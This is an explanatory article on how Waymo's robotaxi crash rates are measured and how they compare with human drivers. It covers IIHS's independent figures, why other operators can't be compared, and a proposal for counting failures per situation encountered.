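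Waymo calculates its crash rate by dividing the crashes it has to report to NHTSA by its mileage. For human drivers, it uses police-reported crashes from the same counties, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its own cars drive most. It raises the human injury figure to allow for the 32 per cent of injury crashes that are not reported to the police. It also counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes. If two people each drive 100 miles and then collide, that is one crash per 200 miles but one crashed vehicle per 100 miles. A company's records cover only its own car in a collision, so the per-vehicle rate is the fair comparison. An earlier version of the comparison appeared in a peer-reviewed journal as *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025).

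The reduction varies a good deal with the type of crash:

| Crashes with a reported injury | Expected from human drivers | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles crossing paths at an intersection | 404 | 15 |
| One vehicle hitting another from behind | 169 | 88 |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 |
| Vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 |
| Motorcycle | 43 | 8 |

Waymo had 96 per cent fewer injury crashes at intersections, where forecasting other drivers and choosing a gap matter most. Any remaining difficulty with prediction now seldom leads to injuries in ordinary junction traffic. The table does not distinguish between cars that judge gaps well and cars that simply wait for large ones. Nearly half of the remaining injury crashes are rear-end collisions, and in most of those the other vehicle probably hit the Waymo.

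These figures show less about how fast the cars are improving. The reduction in injury crashes was 82 per cent after about 170 million miles and again after 271 million, so Waymo's cars must have driven the last 100 million miles about as safely as the earlier ones. The fleet also grew in newer cities such as Austin and Atlanta, which may have hidden some improvement. The reduction in serious-injury crashes was 94 per cent in Waymo's figures to March 2026 and 95 per cent three months later. But Waymo's count of these crashes stayed at about three while the human benchmark grew by eight, and a fleet that wasn't improving would often have such a quarter.

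Another measure moved in the opposite direction. Robotaxi Tracker's *CPUC Quarterly Reports*, which compiles filings with a California regulator, gives 7.1 Waymo collisions per 100,000 trips for the last quarter of 2025, up 0.9. This rate does not account for trip length or collision severity, so it is a poor guide to safety.

### An independent comparison

IIHS made its own comparison in July 2026. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) started with 1,692 federal crash records from mid-2021 to the end of 2024. After removing duplicates, they had 977 incidents. They then dropped incidents that happened off public roads, under manual driving or without a real crash (such as a car scraping its underside on a driveway), and two with incomplete descriptions, which left 736. They read the company's description of each and judged that a reasonable person would have reported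 159 to the police, counting the doubtful ones. Of those, 64 involved a Waymo with no driver.

The rate over about 50 million miles is 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas, a reduction of 68 per cent. This is about twice the one-third reduction that Mueller and colleagues expected from better perception and sober driving alone. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the 2020 study assumed that every car drives itself, but the gap suggests that PAVE was right to expect more from cars that obey the rules.

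Teoh and colleagues found smaller or larger reductions than Waymo depending on the city. The table gives injury crashes per million miles.

| City | Waymo's figures, to June 2026: Waymo / people | IIHS figures, to 2024: Waymo / people |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | 0.67 / 6.71 | 0.31 / 1.27 |
| Phoenix | 0.56 / 1.95 | 0.25 / 1.33 |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 / 2.49 | 0.39 / 1.73 |

In San Francisco, Waymo's estimate of the injury crash rate for human drivers is more than five times IIHS's. The correction for unreported crashes explains only part of the gap. The rest is mainly due to geography, because Waymo compares its cars with drivers on the city's dense streets, while IIHS used a region that includes Oakland. Waymo's method gives a 90 per cent reduction in injury crashes in San Francisco, and IIHS's gives 76 per cent. In Phoenix and Los Angeles, however, the IIHS method gives the larger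 reduction, so Waymo's choices do not consistently favour it. The IIHS figures are based on only 14 Waymo injury crashes across all cities.

IIHS found a reduction of only 35 per cent in San Francisco for crashes of all severities. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that this may be because crashes are not consistently reported to the police.

Both comparisons use a human average that includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, a bar that Streetsblog USA called "way too low". Teoh and colleagues agree that beating it does not make a car "safe". Waymo would also like to compare its cars with sober drivers who are watching the road, but nobody records how many miles such drivers cover. Comparing Waymo's cars with newer human-driven cars is a partial check. A study involving Waymo, using insurance data for 25 million miles, found that the company's cars had 92 per cent fewer bodily injury claims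 than human drivers overall and 90 per cent fewer than drivers of recent models.

Many Waymos also drive with nobody inside to be hurt. In the IIHS sample, 31 of the 64 cars had no occupant, and *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that Waymo drives nearly half its California miles without a passenger. Waymo replies that it also counts injuries to people outside its cars, and that airbags open whether or not anyone is inside. Airbag crashes fell by the same 82 per cent, so empty seats can explain only a small part of the result.

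Teoh and colleagues judged that the Waymo vehicle was, or may have been, the main contributor in only 10 of the 64 crashes. Ten crashes are too few to establish whether perception, prediction or planning fails most often, even if Waymo published full logs for all of them.

### Other operators

No other company can currently be compared this way. According to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026), companies must report crashes to NHTSA but not miles, and Waymo is the only major robotaxi operator that voluntarily releases its driverless mileage. Cruise had 41 driverless crashes in the IIHS sample, but Teoh and colleagues could not calculate a crash rate without its mileage.

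Tesla's 380,000 confirmed driverless miles are too few to support a conclusion about how its cars compare with human drivers. By Waymo's benchmark, human drivers in Austin have 3.25 injury crashes per million miles, or about one over that distance. Tesla would need more than 900,000 miles without an injury crash to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that its rate is lower. Waymo had the same problem early on in Austin, where two crashes serious enough for the police in its first 555,000 miles put its rate 3 per cent above the human one. After 21 million miles, its injury crash rate in the city was 84 per cent below the human rate.

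US federal reporting rules don't cover Chinese fleets, and the human benchmarks in this section all come from American police records. A Chinese operator's crash rate would need a local human benchmark before it could be compared with Waymo's.

### How a car can crash rarely and still fail in rare situations

Suppose a situation such as an officer waving traffic through a red light comes up once in 100,000 miles. A fleet that drives 271 million miles would meet it about 2,700 times. If the car got it wrong half the time, and one mistake in 200 injured somebody, there would be about seven injury crashes. Waymo had roughly 180, so its overall reduction in injury crashes would stay at about 82 per cent even if the car handled the situation perfectly.

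Most mistakes of this kind end harmlessly because other people make allowances or the car stops. A car that freezes in front of a fire engine may cause trouble, but crash statistics will not include it unless there is a collision. Waymo issued recalls after its cars passed stopped school buses and entered closed freeway lanes, though no collisions were reported. Rare situations are hard to measure because they make up so little of all driving, which is much the same reason that Liu and Feng's curse of rarity makes them hard to learn.

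A company can also keep its crash rate low by avoiding hard roads. Waymo's published comparison excludes freeways, because it had driven too few miles on them, and its cities get little or no snow. Teoh and colleagues found that nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with speed limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8 per cent of human crashes. Both comparisons partly adjust for this by excluding freeways from the human figures too, but a crash rate still covers only the driving a company has chosen to attempt.

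Growth in the service area shows that a company trusts its cars in more places, and usually that a regulator does too. But growth also depends on money, depots, maps and permits, and a new suburb with wide, quiet streets adds more area than a difficult city centre. Withdrawals are more informative because the company gives up revenue. Waymo's published crash rate had never included freeways, so it could not reflect the problem that led the company to stop its freeway trips in November 2026.

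Repeat failures after a fix come closer to measuring how a car copes with rare situations. Because they involve the same kind of situation, they show whether the repair covered the whole problem or only the cases that prompted it. By this standard, Waymo's updates for school buses and construction zones did badly in 2026. But a count of repeats leaves out how often the cars met the situation. Eight more incursions into closed lanes in five weeks could mean that the update had barely helped, or that a larger fleet was meeting many more roadworks and handling nearly all of them properly.

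### Counting by situation

The missing denominator is the number of times the cars met each kind of situation, such as a school bus with its lights flashing, a lane closed by cones or a flooded road. A table sorted by situation would give that number, along with how often the cars managed alone, needed remote help or made a mistake. It would show whether an update had lowered the failure rate per encounter, and distinguish a car that handles roadworks from one that seldom meets any.

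Applying the rule for deaths to encounters instead of miles shows that such a table is feasible. About 3,000 encounters without a failure would show, with 95 per cent confidence, that the failure rate is below one in 1,000. If a situation occurs once in 10,000 miles, a fleet needs 30 million miles to collect that many encounters, and Waymo drives that distance in about eight weeks. Showing a rate below one in 100,000 would take about 15 years at that pace, so the method would detect moderately frequent failures long before it could show that failures were very rare.

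A car that fails to recognise a construction zone will not log that it encountered one, so a count based on the car's own logs would leave out the worst failures. The company would have to find encounters in some other way, for example from road authorities' schedules of planned closures or by having people review recordings.

No American operator appears to publish such a table. Waymo's public files are more detailed than most and list every crash with its type and federal report number, but a type such as "front-to-rear" describes how two vehicles touched, not what the car misunderstood. According to Teoh and colleagues, NHTSA staff sorted the crash reports of automated vehicles by crash type and by the movement that preceded the crash. They recommend adding standard mileage figures by month and location to the federal data, along with a clear record of whether a remote person was driving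 or only advising. An outsider could use the existing files to sort Waymo's crashes by situation, but the files don't record the encounters that went well.
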